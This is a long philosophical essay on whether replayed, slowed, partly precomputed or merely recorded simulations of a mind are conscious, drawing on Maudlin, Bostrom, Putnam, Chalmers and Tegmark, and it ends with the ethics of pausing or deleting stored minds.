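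Few people will think that the scattered neurons see green. But blocking or cutting the connections doesn't change the firing, because the clamp had already stopped the neurons from influencing when the others fired. Someone who thinks the playback produces the experience in the intact brain therefore has to explain why these later changes would end it. Someone who disagrees has to explain why identical firing produces an experience in the original but not in the playback. The obvious explanation is that the neurons cause one another to fire in the original, while in the playback they don't.

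The scenario is a version of Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, in which "impulse cartridges" stimulate disconnected neurons at the right moments. Maudlin thinks Zuboff's story poses no problem for a computationalist, because the scattered brain isn't running the same program as the original. In the original brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A hadn't, but the cartridges make B fire whether or not A does.

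Gidon and colleagues also consider what existing theories imply:

- Theories that place consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field could allow her to see green until the surgeons remove the visual cortex, which alters the field.
- Integrated information theory implies that she loses consciousness as soon as the playback begins, because the clamp overrules every interaction between the neurons.
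- By their estimate, several other theories give no clear reason to deny that even the scattered neurons are conscious. One is the global neuronal workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.
- Their own dendritic integration theory, which concerns how certain cells in the cortex combine their inputs, gives no verdict.

Their reading of the workspace theory is questionable. They reason that a replay could reproduce the pattern of activity involved in broadcasting. But broadcasting normally means that a signal in one place affects what happens elsewhere, and under the clamp the signal doesn't affect any neuron's firing. A supporter of the theory could therefore deny from the start that the replay is conscious, without adding an assumption.

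Gidon and colleagues argue the other side by comparing the brain to other organs. If we replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood, even though the cells no longer triggered one another. A replayed stomach would digest food. They ask why the brain should be different. One answer is that pumping is just moving blood in the right way, so a replayed heart still pumps, but a calculator that plays back the digits 12 after someone types 7 + 5 hasn't added anything. The comparison supports the view that a replay is conscious only if consciousness resembles pumping, and a functionalist who cares about causal organisation denies that it does.

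Nobody can run the experiment, because the largest electrode array cited has 65,536 channels and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Smaller replays might still raise the issue. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see simple shapes and colours. If seeing requires neurons to influence one another, adding electrodes should eventually make vision worse, because the prosthesis would control too much of the cortex. But if the controlled cortex sent the rest of the brain exactly the normal signals, the patient would report normal vision either way, so it is hard to see how reports could reveal when this happens.

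### A replay that does nothing

Three years later, the same researchers simulated a replay that never intervenes. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a miniature visual system with two input nodes and five neurons. A green light switches on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. A red or blue light switches on at most one node, and only one neuron fires. The five neurons stand in for whatever larger computation a reader thinks is conscious.

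The researchers recorded the response to green and played it back through a simulated clamp that monitors each neuron and supplies current only when its voltage differs from the recording. In the dark, the clamp supplied the input the nodes would have sent. Under a red light, one node was already active, so the clamp supplied only the other's input. Under a green light, the clamp supplied nothing because the neurons' voltages already matched the recording.

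In the green case, the neurons drive one another as they would if the clamp were off. But while the clamp is on, they would have fired the same way under any light, so the researchers call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". If the experience of hue depends on a computation, and the computation depends on what the neurons would have done under other light, then switching on an idle clamp changes or abolishes the experience. The researchers compare the clamp to Harry Frankfurt's case of a hidden device that would force a man named Jones to commit a crime if he wavered. Jones never wavers, so the device does nothing, and Frankfurt judges him responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

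This case is simpler than Olympia because the working parts are the original neurons, not a substitute arm. But Klein's approach handles it more easily. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. Likewise, the neurons keep their dispositions and exercise them, while the clamp is ready to interfere but doesn't. Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamp is part of the computation, because it makes other states unreachable and so changes the system's functional organisation. That is true of the neurons and clamp together, but a functionalist can say that the experience belongs to the neurons alone.

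In living tissue the clamp would always be making corrections, because random noise keeps pushing voltages away from the recording. A deterministic computer has no such noise, so the slow simulation is a clean example. Suppose an operator spends each year-long gap comparing the memory with a saved copy, ready to restore any number that has changed, but none ever has. The operator's readiness to intervene still removes many counterfactuals, including what would have happened if someone had turned off the stove. Yet it is hard to believe that the person's headache depends on whether the operator is on duty.

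Integrated information theory does have that kind of consequence, since by the researchers' analysis even an idle clamp greatly reduces the network's integrated information. They think this is less of a problem for the theory than for functionalism, because the theory ties consciousness to what a system is rather than what it does.

### Half computed, half loaded

The operator can also calculate some cells of the grid and load the rest from the trace. Every cell still has its original value at every step, so the person reports nothing unusual. The proportion of cells loaded is a poor guide to how conscious the mind is, so a mind with half its cells loaded is not necessarily half conscious.

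Suppose the computer calculates the left half of the simulated brain and loads the right half from disk. The left half works normally but receives recorded signals from the right, which resembles the earlier case of a mind with a recorded street. Now suppose the simulation is a three-dimensional grid in which each cell's next value depends on itself and the six cells that share a face with it, and the computer calculates and loads alternate cells, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The computer still calculates half the cells, but it loads all six neighbours of each calculated cell, so no calculated cell can ever affect another. If experience requires influence to spread through a large system, the left-and-right arrangement may preserve much of the experience, while the chessboard arrangement eliminates it.

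Mixing loaded and calculated states over time has similar effects. If the computer loads every second state and calculates the ones in between, no state has any influence beyond the next step. If it loads only one state in 10,000, each simulated second starts from a loaded state and then runs normally.

The operator could move from a run to a replay by switching one cell at a time from calculation to loading. This resembles Chalmers's series of brains with more and more silicon, and the person praises the same red uniforms at every stage. But the analogy is weaker than it was for the slowed clock, because Chalmers's principle covers systems whose parts depend on one another in the same way, and each switch removes some of that dependence. His argument also assumes a rational subject whose mind is working properly. Once the states of the speech-producing cells are loaded from the disk, the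 person would say "my head hurts" even if the operator had deleted every trace of pain from the rest of the brain. An error in that report would be much less surprising than one made by a rational subject.

### Hashlife

Some real programs for the Game of Life combine calculation with stored results. One is Hashlife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984. In the game, influence travels at most one cell per step, so a block of 8 by 8 cells determines what its central 4 by 4 cells will be two steps later, whatever lies outside the block. A block 1,024 cells wide determines its central 512 by 512 cells 256 steps later. Hashlife calculates such a result once and stores it. When the same block appears again, anywhere in the grid and at any time, the program looks up the result and skips the steps in between.

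This resembles a replay, except that Hashlife finds the next state by the contents of the block rather than by step number. If one cell had been different, Hashlife would have looked up another result or worked out a new one, so it preserves counterfactual structure from one end of the jump to the other. On a repeated block, though, the grid never passes through the 255 states in between, whereas a replay goes through every state without any of them leading to the next.

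A small stored table doesn't seem objectionable. Many ordinary programs for the Game of Life find each cell's next value in a table of 512 entries, one for every arrangement of the cell and its eight neighbours, and nobody would call that a replay. Larger tables are more troubling. Suppose a three-dimensional version of Hashlife has already simulated one second of the simulated person's headache and stored the results. If the operator starts the same simulation again, the program might cover the whole second with a single look-up. A functionalist who cares only about the relation between inputs and outputs won't object, but one who cares about the steps between them will say that no headache occurs the second time, because the program skips those steps.

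### A second headache, or none?

We are assuming that the person had a headache during the original run. Whether the replay adds another headache depends partly on how we count experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He calls one view Duplication, on which there are two experiences that feel the same, and the other Unification, on which there is one experience with two physical bases.

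Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, he argues, chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nothing we did could cause pain. Unification also implies that your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that some other brain had already gone through.

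| | The operator computes the run again | The operator replays it, if loading is enough for experience | The operator replays it, if experience requires computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | A second headache | A second headache | No second headache |
| Unification | Nothing added | Nothing added | Nothing added |

If Unification is true, the replay adds no experience, but neither does a second computed run. Most people who doubt that replays are conscious don't want to accept that about the second run. If they accept Duplication instead, they need a separate reason why loading recorded states isn't enough for consciousness.

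Bostrom's discussion of faulty computers suggests a reason to doubt that a replay is conscious. Suppose some logic gates break down during a run, and random signals happen to supply the outputs that the gates should have produced. The computer goes through all the right states, but Bostrom, using Klein's framework, judges that it has only mimicked the computation, because the gates' dispositions didn't produce those outputs. A replay also reaches the right states without using those dispositions, although it gets them from a recording rather than by luck. By this standard, the replay isn't a second implementation, so replaying a simulated headache doesn't produce a second one.

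Bostrom's argument also bears on Maudlin's. Bostrom imagines a computer made of thick wires and inserts an insulating sheet along the middle of every wire and component, where no current was crossing anyway. This leaves two computers side by side, each running the mind, and he concludes that the insulation turns one stream of experience into two. Yet the insulation leaves the actual currents unchanged and affects only what would have happened if something had blocked one side. Someone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion therefore allows unused possibilities to affect how much experience there is, which Maudlin's Supervenience seems to rule out. Someone who defends Maudlin's argument can instead deny that the insulation could have created a second mind.

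Bostrom also argues that experience can come in fractional amounts. If a computer's gates follow their rules only with a certain probability, and on one occasion happen to get everything right, he thinks the result might be 0.85 of a mind. Any pain would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain with one sufferer than with two. He offers this as a way for experience to fade without the subject being wrong about its quality. Extending the idea to the partly loaded simulation would avoid a sharp cut-off between run and replay, but the extension isn't straightforward, because a cell that takes its value from a disk doesn't follow F at all, even unreliably.

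### A slow run that computes every step

For someone who accepts that the closed simulation is conscious at normal speed, the positions on replay lead to these verdicts:

| What experience depends on | Replay | Run at one step a year, with every state computed |
|---|---|---|
| The right states in the right order | Conscious | Conscious |
| Present physical activity alone | Unsettled, since copying and computing are different activities | Active only at the ticks, with the same operations as a fast run |
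| What the system would have done | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Parts that exercise the right dispositions | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated cause and effect in the hardware | Depends on the hardware, not on the simulated mind | Depends on the hardware, not on the simulated mind |

In the last row, the result under integrated information theory could be different for a replay on a computer than for the clamped brain. Clamping real neurons so that they can't interact removes the causal structure that integrated information is a measure of, but a computer that loads states may be physically much like one that calculates them.

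None of the objections to replay applies to the slow run. State 5,000 still causes state 5,001 a year later, and would have caused a different state if the stove had been off. Maudlin himself considers a computer that completes one cycle every 1,000 years. He finds it "exceedingly odd" that such a machine should be conscious, but sees no way to turn that oddness into a rational objection to computationalism.

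He adds that the machine might spend 999 years of every 1,000 in pieces scattered far apart. That is a harder case for anyone who thinks counterfactual structure matters. A computer waiting for its next tick can respond correctly to whatever its memory contains, but scattered parts can do so only if somebody reassembles them. Someone could reasonably require the structure to stay in place for as long as the experience lasts, and so object to the dismantled machine but not to the waiting one.

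## Could a written description of a computation be conscious?

A computer that takes one step every 1,000 years is still computing, but a description on a shelf does nothing. Such a description could take three forms. The program alone is just the rule F, which is the same for every life the grid could hold. The program with its starting state, s(0), specifies one life, because F and s(0) together determine every later state. The full trace lists all those states in order.

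The two descriptions differ greatly in size. Suppose the grid has a million cells and each takes one byte to write down (a simulated person would need far more). The program and its starting state take about a megabyte, however long the simulated life lasts. The trace takes about 10 gigabytes for a simulated second and 864 terabytes for a simulated day. A reader could work out the whole trace from the program and starting state, but only by doing all the computing.

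The program alone is a poor candidate for consciousness, because its rule is the same whether the simulation contains someone with a headache, someone on holiday or only an empty grid. The other two candidates are harder to dismiss.

### Goetz's dilemma

Phil Goetz wrote *The conscious tape* after reading William Rapaport, who separates the claim that cognition is computable from the claim that it is computation. Goetz noticed that he switched between the two claims in his own computational view of consciousness, and that each seemed impossible by itself.

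If consciousness is the output of a computation, it doesn't matter which algorithm or machine produced it. A Turing machine could write that output on a tape, and the tape would be conscious. One could object that the output is conscious only while a running machine is producing it. Goetz answers that the tape holds the same information, and that a computationalist already accepts that this information can be conscious in neurons or in Tinkertoy wheels. He doesn't see why going from a changing representation to a static one is a bigger step than going from Tinkertoys to neurons.

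If consciousness is the activity of computing, it matters how the machine gets its answer. But Goetz thinks that a computational analysis counts only outputs and internal representations, and never credits one algorithm with an extra product that another lacks. One could also measure a computer's waste heat or its running time, but he doubts that either makes anything conscious. (If long running times did, he jokes, Windows Vista would be conscious.)

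This second half of the dilemma is weaker. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. They carry out different computations despite having the same outputs, and a functionalist can treat that difference as important. Goetz could reply that a tape can record the intermediate steps too. In that case, the argument should be about a tape that holds the full trace.

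One commenter accepted that the tape would be conscious because it held a complete history of the computation, which seemed rich enough to be a mind. A tape holding only a chess move had seemed too small. Another commenter answered that a full debugging log of a program is not the program, though a machine that replayed the log would reproduce the consciousness. This distinction is odd, because the replay only adds copying.

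A better reply is that a Turing machine has a head that moves and writes as well as a tape, so someone who keeps only the tape has thrown away part of the computer. Goetz overlooks this in the comparison. Neurons and Tinkertoys can both be built into systems in which one state produces the next, but a tape alone is not such a system. Another commenter imagined an uploaded mind whose operator saves its state and stops it. On this account, the saved state keeps the ability to think consciously but isn't conscious, because it isn't thinking.

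Another commenter imagined a powerful computer leaving Earth in a sealed box, with nobody ever receiving its output. The commenter would still much rather it simulated people in utopia than people in hell, and concluded that doing the calculations makes a moral difference. The example shows that consciousness can't depend on output reaching somebody, but not that running the calculations matters, because it includes no comparison with a box whose computer is switched off.

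### A book of Einstein's brain

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (in *The Mind's I*, 1981) is about an imaginary book with a page for each neuron in Einstein's brain. Each page gives the numbers needed to work out when that neuron fires. To talk to Einstein, the reader converts a spoken question into activity in the neurons for hearing, follows the effects from page to page, and converts the resulting activity in the neurons for speech into an answer. At a page a second, looking once at the pages for all 86 billion neurons would take about 2,700 years.

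The book is a program with a starting state. A reader who works through it does the same job as the clerk with pencil and paper, so a functionalist who accepts that the clerk's simulated person is conscious should accept that Einstein is conscious too while the reader is working. But a closed book contains only what a reader would need to work out Einstein's answers, not the answers themselves. Different questions would lead to different conversations, so anyone who thinks the closed book is conscious has to say which conversation Einstein is having.

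The closed simulation avoids this difficulty. It takes no input, so its rule and first state determine a single life.

### Skipping to the end

John Regehr's essay *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* arrives at the unread description by starting with a running simulation and having it do less and less. A compiler might save time by not applying the rule to large empty regions. Hashlife goes further and skips steps whose results it has stored. Regehr thinks simulated people couldn't feel either shortcut, because the rules of their universe stay the same. He then imagines a universe that provably runs down to a known dead state, so the program can replace the first state with the last and stop. He thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree, so either Hashlife isn't a valid way to simulate conscious beings, or perhaps we don't need to run the simulation at all.

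But the final state of such a universe may contain no information about anyone who lived in it. In the Game of Life, many different patterns die out and leave the same empty grid. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that we can't learn what happened in between from a program that goes straight to the end. After a reader told him about Hashlife, Egan doubted that it could efficiently skip steps in a simulated human body, because patterns that perform complex computations are unlikely to benefit from it.

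Regehr's other example, Time Warp, is harder to answer. Time Warp runs a simulation on many processors and lets some of them get ahead of their neighbours. If a message arrives that should have affected an earlier step, the computer goes back to that step and computes again from there. A simulated person might break a leg twice this way, or be dead for a while and then alive again. The computer calculated the discarded states in the ordinary way, each from the one before. Someone who thinks computing the right states is enough for experience should therefore accept that the discarded injury hurt, although nobody in the final history remembers it.

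Regehr considers six explanations for these oddities, including souls and the possibility that "self-awareness" makes no technical sense. He prefers the most radical one, that all mathematically describable systems already exist.

### A headache in a rock

The marks on a tape describe a headache only if there is a convention for which mark stands for which cell. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that computation can't be a foundation for the study of the mind because such conventions are too easy to find.

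Light and gravity from outside keep changing an ordinary object, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. Chalmers sets out Putnam's example of an object, say a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07. We call the rock's condition in each of the seven minutes r1 to r7. To make the rock implement a machine that alternates between states A and B, we label r1, r3, r5 and r7 as A and the rest as B. We can also label the same seven conditions as part of a simulated headache.

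| Minute beginning | Condition of the rock | Label for the alternating machine | Label for the simulated headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | A | s(5,000) |
| 12:01 | r2 | B | s(5,001) |
| 12:02 | r3 | A | s(5,002) |
| 12:03 | r4 | B | s(5,003) |
| 12:04 | r5 | A | s(5,004) |
| 12:05 | r6 | B | s(5,005) |
| 12:06 | r7 | A | s(5,006) |

The labels fit because we chose them to fit. With 10,000 shorter intervals, we could label the rock's states to match a whole simulated second. If passing through states that someone could label this way is enough for a headache, the rock has a headache, along with every other experience that takes the same number of steps. Searle similarly said that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar.

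The argument is at least as much of a problem for the claim that a tape is conscious as for the claim that a running computer is. A tape doesn't have to pass through any states, so anything with enough distinguishable parts would count as one. For example, we could label 10,000 patches of a wall as the frames of the trace.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches only the trace of one run. That isn't enough on the counterfactual account of implementation, because a slight change in the rock's surroundings could have put it in a condition with no label, and the labels don't cover machine states that this run never reaches. Chalmers says a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system.

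He then shows that Putnam could easily repair the argument by giving the rock a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. One dial setting covers the actual run, and other settings cover runs from other starting points. With suitable labels, this rock would go from any state to the right next one. It therefore implements every machine that takes no input and whose states have no parts. The closed simulation takes no input, so the rock would implement it too if we treated each grid as a single state with no parts.

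To solve this, Chalmers requires each cell of the grid to correspond to its own region of the object, and each region to change correctly for every combination of values in the other regions. An object could meet this requirement without really performing the computation only if every part kept a record of the previous condition of all the parts. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. With a million cells, the object would become larger than the universe in far fewer steps. Such objects are still logically possible, and Chalmers leaves open how to exclude them.

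The trace on a disk fails this test, as a replay does, though Chalmers notes Maudlin's doubt that unused possibilities matter to conscious experience.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues only that, over a finite time, every open physical system implements the trace of a given automaton executing its program. A single run needs only one label per step, so the records no longer grow out of control. If unused possibilities make no difference to experience, this weaker claim may be all that Putnam's argument needs. Someone who thinks a trace is enough for a headache therefore can't use Chalmers's argument to rule out headaches in rocks.

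### Dust and memory sticks

*Permutation City* accepts this conclusion and calls it the "dust theory". A reader's summary in the LessWrong discussion *getting over dust theory* starts from the idea that the physical world, including consciousness, is just a succession of states. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the states occur in order or in the same place. The bits that describe our universe would then also describe a vast number of others.

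On this theory, the operator cannot affect whether the simulated headache occurs, because the headache's states already exist somewhere in the dust. Readers have asked Egan why his characters pursue their goals if the same events must happen anyway. He replies that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story.

*Dust*, a web page about the novel, objects that a computer can't calculate the Copy's states out of order. That is a problem for how Egan's hero discovers the theory, but the theory itself doesn't need a computer.

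Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. His objection is empirical. If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, those with chaotic surroundings would outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. Our universe is far more orderly than a typical arrangement would be. This argument assumes that we can count arrangements and should expect to be in a typical one. A defender could answer that orderly arrangements somehow count for more, but then something other than the dust determines what we should expect to see, which is close to what Egan suspects the theory is missing.

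The physicist Max Tegmark reaches a similar position by a different argument. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), he holds that every simulated universe corresponds to a mathematical structure that exists whether or not anyone runs the simulation. The program for our universe may be short, and a computer would only need to describe the universe's history, not compute it, so the complete description would probably fit on a memory stick. Tegmark finds it absurd that whether the stick exists should affect whether what it describes is real. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) asks what difference it makes to a self-aware being whether someone outside its world simulates that world or merely imagines it.

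In Tegmark's view, the headache exists with or without the memory stick. He is not saying that the stick is conscious. He does ask whether running a simulation could make its universe exist "more" in some meaningful sense, and he connects this question to the unsolved problem of calculating what an observer should expect to perceive.

Tegmark's view appeals to Regehr partly because it removes the need to explain what is special about the equations of our universe. But one of his commenters points out that we can't use it to determine whether a particular simulation is self-aware. Knowing that the multiverse contains every possible painful punch doesn't help you find out whether a particular punch hurt. Similarly, an operator deciding whether to run a painful simulation needs an answer for the specific computer running it.

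### Must one state cause the next?

The requirement that each state cause the next, which counted against the replay, would also exclude a trace on a disk and a cloud of dust. Egan anticipates this objection and answers that, according to the dust theory, causality is nothing more than the correlations between states. Each frame of a trace equals F of the frame before, so the frames are as well correlated as the states of a run.

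But even someone who reduces causation to correlation can distinguish a trace from a run by looking at more than one simulated life. In a working computer, the next tick applies F to whatever grid is in memory, and we can check this with as many grids as we like. On a disk, the data after a grid is whatever somebody wrote there. The frames of the trace match the rule because an earlier run produced them in that order.

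This seems the most natural way to deny that a written trace is conscious. But it makes having a headache depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, which Maudlin objected to. Something like Klein's account of dispositions might avoid the problem.

### How much work does the reader do?

Another approach is to ask how much of the computing we do ourselves when we interpret an object. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) considers using a waterfall to play chess. We would need a procedure to convert each chess position into a starting condition of the water, and the water's final condition into a good move. Almost certainly, any such procedure would solve the chess problem without using the waterfall in any essential way. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could be replaced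 by an equally good one that doesn't, using similar time and memory. If he is right, the claim that the waterfall has nothing to do with chess doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they look for the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time (polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, they translate the second into the first. If the translating program is allowed polynomial time, it can solve the second problem itself, and every problem counts as hardest. So they commonly limit the program to a tiny working memory. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translating program is too weak to perform either one by itself.

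*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a LessWrong post, gives a simpler example. By Putnam's standard, a list of consecutive integers implements any computation, because we can pair each integer with the step with that number. But this pairing is just a numbered list of the computation's steps.

Aaronson is asking whether computations have meaning, and he doesn't offer ease of decoding as a test for consciousness. If it were used as one, the rock would fail because the labels contain the full description of the headache. The program with its starting state would also fail, because the reader has to carry out 6,000 steps to find out how the person feels at step 6,000. The trace would pass, because the reader only has to turn to page 6,000. Ease of decoding is therefore a poor sign of thinking, since it favours a finished record over a book that could answer new questions.

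In the thread on *The conscious tape*, one commenter suggests measuring the length of the shortest program that would turn the bits into something we could understand. By this measure, the program with its starting state does well because its interpreter is short, though slow. The rock still fails because its table of labels is as long as the trace. Another commenter objects that a small change to the interpreter might turn a good simulated world into a much worse one. If both interpreters are equally short, we can't use length to determine which world is the real content of the tape.

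The thread also compares the rock's labels to a one-time pad, a cipher that scrambles a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose the operator encrypts the trace this way and stores the result on one disk and the key on another. Each disk alone looks like random noise, but a simple operation on each pair of bits recovers the trace. If the original trace was conscious, it is unclear whether the headache now belongs to both disks together and whether erasing the key would end it. These questions don't arise for someone who thinks a headache requires running the computation, because on that view the trace never had one.

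### One reading for a mind and its world

Rival readings of the marks are harder to sustain if a single reading must produce more. We could require one decoding, the same for every cell and every step, that yields both a mind and a lawful world around it, with the two affecting each other by the rules A and B. The world would then limit how we may interpret the marks, as well as give the mind something to interact with.

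Suppose someone reads the marks for pain as marks for pleasure. On that reading, the person feels pleasure on touching a hot stove, yet snatches their hand away and avoids the stove for a week. The person's own complaints already count against this reading, and the street provides many more ways to check it.

A rough calculation shows how strict this requirement is. Fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ decodings can be written in k bits or less. If a state takes S bits to write down, the rule allows at most 2ˢ different histories of a given length, one for each starting state. Consider a record of N random bits, and only decodings that never read two different records as the same history. The probability that at least one of the short decodings turns the record into a lawful history is less than

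2^(k + 1 + S − N).

For the grid of a million cells, S is 8 million, and N is about 80 billion for a simulated second. If we allow decodings of up to a million bits, the exponent is about minus 80 billion, so nobody will find such a history in a rock by luck.

Most of this strictness comes from the limit on the decoding. Without that limit, Putnam can choose a new label for every moment, so he can attach a complete grid, including the street, to each condition of the rock, as the table above does. Requiring a lawful world therefore excludes rocks and dust only if we have already restricted the decodings.

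The test also doesn't exclude a trace that records the world along with the mind. The operator's saved states contain both the mind and the street in one simple code, and they follow one rule from start to finish, so they pass the test as well as the running computer does. A trace of the mind alone would do worse, though a reader could still work out much of the street from what the person saw.

A commenter on Goetz's post treats consciousness as a relation between a mind and a universe. Suppose someone in our universe simulates another universe containing a mind, and saves the final state on a tape. On this proposal, the mind is conscious in the simulated universe, but not in ours unless the two interacted during the run. In reply, the commenter was asked whether a universe can't also be represented as information. If it can, the tape can hold the universe as well as the mind. Otherwise,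 the proposal seems to require that minds be surrounded by some special consciousness-inducing material.

If the tape also records a world, we have an excellent reason to read it as the record of someone's headache. But to deny that the record itself feels pain, we still need to say that consciousness requires causation between the states, or something similar.

### Is anything owed to a stored mind?

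Nisan, the commenter on *The conscious tape* who was unsure about waking the person in a dormant machine, also asks what would count as running the machine. The first state and the number N are enough to specify state N, so Nisan wonders whether it would be enough to start a counter and say that the machine is running. Nisan adds that if we don't need to turn the machine on, perhaps we might as well destroy it, because the abstract mathematical machine will still exist.

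The counter does no more than the list of integers did, so it can't replace running the machine. Another commenter answers both suggestions by imagining a comatose patient in place of the machine. Nobody thinks that starting a stopwatch makes the patient well, or that we may kill the patient because an abstract patient will survive. The comparison is effective against anyone who uses Tegmark's view to excuse deleting minds, because the same reasoning would excuse killing anyone. Nisan replies that a patient who wakes up will interact with the world, whereas the person in the machine can't, and suggests that a right to exist can't be meaningfully separated from a right to interact with the world.

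What we owe a stored mind probably depends on what is stored. If an operator pauses someone who expected to meet friends the next day, deleting the saved state takes away the rest of that person's life. Killing a patient under anaesthetic is wrong for a similar reason, even if the patient feels nothing. An invented starting state that nobody has run is a harder case. It might include memories and plans, but nobody has lived with them, so deleting it seems closer to not having a child than to killing someone. A scan of an adult brain is more like the paused person, because its memories and plans come from a real life.

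If a trace breaks off in the middle of a life, the computer could load the last state recorded in it and carry on from there. Such a trace therefore contains a paused person as well as a very detailed biography, and we seem to owe the trace whatever we owe a paused person.

If the trace itself is conscious and records a terrible headache, it is hard to say how much pain an operator would prevent by erasing it on a given day. The trace is static, so the headache doesn't happen at any particular time.

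Having to keep a stored mind safe doesn't necessarily mean having to run it at once. If the mind feels nothing in storage, waiting doesn't hurt, though the person could lose their friends outside during a long wait. One commenter in the thread would copy the machine's contents to a secure place, then either add input devices right away or first run it for as long as the people inside would have wanted. The operator should also check what was happening when the machine stopped. If the person was in severe pain, the next step will continue it, so it would be kinder to find a way to relieve the pain before restarting the machine.
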